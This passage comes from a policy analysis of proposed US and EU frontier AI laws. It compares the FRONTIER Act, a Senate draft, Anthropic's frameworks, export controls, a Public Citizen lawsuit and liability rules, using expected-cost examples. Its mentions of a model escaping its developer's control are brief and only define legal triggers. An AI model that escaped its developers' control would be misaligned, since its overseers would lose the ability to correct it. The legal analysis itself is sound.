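Of these duties, only the one to report disasters that have already happened depends on harm. Developers would have to report a theft of model weights even if it injured nobody, whereas SB 53 does not require a report in that case. Breaching the transparency rules could cost them up to $1 million a day.

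The licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weaker test than Hand's formula. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion of benefits and, without the $300 million precaution, $1 billion of expected harm. The developer could skip the precaution and still meet the bill's definition, whereas Hand's formula would require the precaution. The bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could close some of the gap.

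The bill's strongest power is an emergency order by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and ordinary court review would not be available until a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. A developer that defied an order for 30 days could owe $300 million, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

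SB 1047 left "imminent" undefined. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary act as soon as such a chance existed, even if the disaster was years away. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which would limit the power to emergencies.

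The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the bill aims to override the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would replace them with broadly similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could help enforce. States would keep their generally applicable laws, probably including ordinary negligence law, so federal rules on conduct would apply alongside state liability for harm.

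### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps.

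This would let an official enforce the flexible standard of negligence law before an injury occurs. It might also leave the developer to supply the evidence, which would matter if experts disagreed about the risk. But the senators had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

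In 2024, Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm occurs, but it has since accepted more of it. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. An agency could seek penalties for a missing evaluation whether or not harm followed, and the penalties would rise with the company's revenue. Anthropic also thought governments should eventually be able to block or deter dangerous models, but it offered several ways to do so without choosing one.

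In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a much narrower blocking power than the FRONTIER Act's. To trigger this power, a risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order and could not issue one itself.

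Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the court procedure. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably do so anyway, since that danger is the reason for the petition. The lack of deference is a more serious obstacle, because the department would have to prove a disputed technical case quickly to someone with no expertise in AI.

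The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic had warned of the same danger in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escapes from containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override state law.

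### Proposals based on lawsuits

Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft of 7 October, would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has gone further with a model bill for strict liability. Both proposals would strengthen victims' claims, but a developer could still owe more than it could pay.

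| Law or proposal | What switches on the main duties | What enforcement requires | Stages it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | Training above 10^26 operations, with most duties for large companies | A breach | Mainly internal use and release |
| **RAISE Act (New York)** | The same | A breach | The same, plus registration before training |
| **Illinois act** | The same | A breach, which yearly audits may reveal | The same as New York |
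| **EU AI Act** | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | A breach, or serious concern about a risk | Release in the EU, and the training that leads to it |
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Harm from a defective product | Harm | Release |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | A breach; for an emergency order, an imminent catastrophic risk | Training, internal use and release |
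| **Senate draft** | Developing the most advanced models | Probably a failure to take reasonable steps; for blocking, a finding that a model is unsafe | At least release |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | Training above 10^25 operations, plus high revenue or spending | A breach; under one option, a significant remaining risk | Security during training; risks from internal use and release |
| **Anthropic's October draft** | Developing frontier models | For blocking, an imminent risk and a court order | At least internal use and release |
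| **CLAIM Act and strict liability bill** | Mainly harm | Harm | Any stage that causes the harm |

### The Fable export controls and the Public Citizen lawsuit

The federal government has already restricted frontier models without any of these bills. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The White House had grown more concerned about frontier AI in April, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. Officials considered requiring review of such models before release, but an executive order in June made review voluntary.

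Export controls have an act-centred trigger: the developer breaks the law by giving access to an unauthorised person, and the government doesn't have to show that the person did any damage. These controls can also cover internal use, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. But citizenship is a poor measure of danger, since a British doctor would lose access to the model while an American criminal would keep it.

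Export controls are also hard to challenge, because the main American statute exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding, a hearing if the developer asked for one, and eventual court review. It would also forbid federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as competition with China.

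Hashim thinks Anthropic's October draft reflects the company's experience of a hostile executive branch. The worry is reasonable, since officials with the power to block models could use it against companies they dislike. Published reasons and fast court review would address this worry while compromising safety less than making a dangerous model very hard to block.

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

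California's unfair competition law lets a court order a company to stop an unfair practice before it causes a disaster. Since 2004, however, a private claimant must show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter the practice. In effect, the law has an intermediate trigger, because a group that has suffered a small loss can ask for an order against a much larger danger.

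The nonprofits still face a difficult case. They must persuade a judge that developing frontier models is itself unfair, even though California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate that work mainly through disclosure. Without a regulator's help, the judge would also have to decide which models the order covered and what would make them safe enough for development to resume.

The federal bills differ on such lawsuits. Anthropic's October draft would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would probably rule out the order the nonprofits want. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in force, so a similar lawsuit might survive.

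### Using a broken safety rule to prove negligence

A legislature can connect the triggers by letting victims use the breach of a safety rule as proof of negligence. In many American states, a court will treat a company as negligent if it broke a safety law without an excuse and the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. California courts presume negligence in such cases but let the company rebut the presumption. Some other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. Under all of these approaches, the victim must still prove that the breach caused the injury.

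This link can greatly improve deterrence when a developer can afford to pay for the harm it causes. In the earlier example, skipping the $300 million precaution raised the chance of a $5 billion accident by 10 percentage points, which adds $500 million of expected harm. If victims had a 50 percent chance of proving negligence, the developer would expect to pay $250 million and would skip the precaution. If a clear safety rule raised that chance to 90 percent, the developer would expect to pay $450 million and would take the precaution. For the $1 trillion catastrophe, a developer with $100 billion would expect to pay only $90 million even at 90 percent, so the link would not be enough to deter it.

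Treating a breach of a safety framework as negligence would work badly where the law makes developers write their own frameworks. A developer that promised careful tests and skipped one would be easier to sue than a rival that promised nothing, so developers would have a reason to promise less. A minimum standard for all developers, which the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set, would reduce this problem. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, according to Gluck, but a court might still consider a breach in an ordinary negligence case.

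The EU's Product Liability Directive contains a similar link. A court must presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet a compulsory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Courts have not yet decided whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are requirements of this kind. The directive also lets a court presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, or if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This should help victims who cannot tell what went wrong inside a model.

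### Protection from liability in return for audits

Lawmakers could also reward safe conduct by protecting developers from lawsuits. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to join, and certification would protect them from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

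This approach is attractive because someone would check a developer's conduct before an accident, and the developer would know in advance what it had to do. Private organisations might also update their standards faster than a legislature could. The protection would cover misuse, where it is least clear that the developer should be held responsible for what someone else chose to do.

The main objection is that liability would give a certified developer no financial reason to do more than the standard required. Suppose a further precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion misuse accident by 1 percentage point. A developer liable for the accident would take the precaution because it would save $50 million in expected damages, while a protected developer would save nothing and so would leave it out. A stricter standard could make up for some of this, but the organisations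 that wrote it would know less about each model than its developer.

Protection from liability does much less damage when liability would deter poorly anyway. Suppose the same $20 million would remove 0.01 percentage points of risk from the $1 trillion catastrophe. That would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but a developer with $100 billion would save only $10 million in expected liability, so it would skip the precaution with or without protection. A legislature might therefore protect developers only against losses beyond what they could pay. This would preserve most of the deterrence, but developers would have little reason to join, because they never expected to pay those losses.

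If developers choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will attract customers. Because victims of misuse could no longer sue the developer, the public would bear more of the losses. Government oversight can help only if officials notice poor certification and withdraw the certifier's authority before a disaster happens.

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Anthropic supports a similar position in its June framework and opposes any immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability for developers that comply. The FRONTIER Act does not protect developers from lawsuits either, but it limits lawsuits against the organisations that assess them. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing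 evidence of wilful misconduct.

One reason to treat assessors differently is that few would accept the work if one missed fault could bankrupt them, and none could pay for a catastrophe. The bill instead would require the government to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out not to be safe enough. An assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives assessors good reason to report faults, although a lenient assessor may keep both its licence and its customers for years if no fault comes to light.
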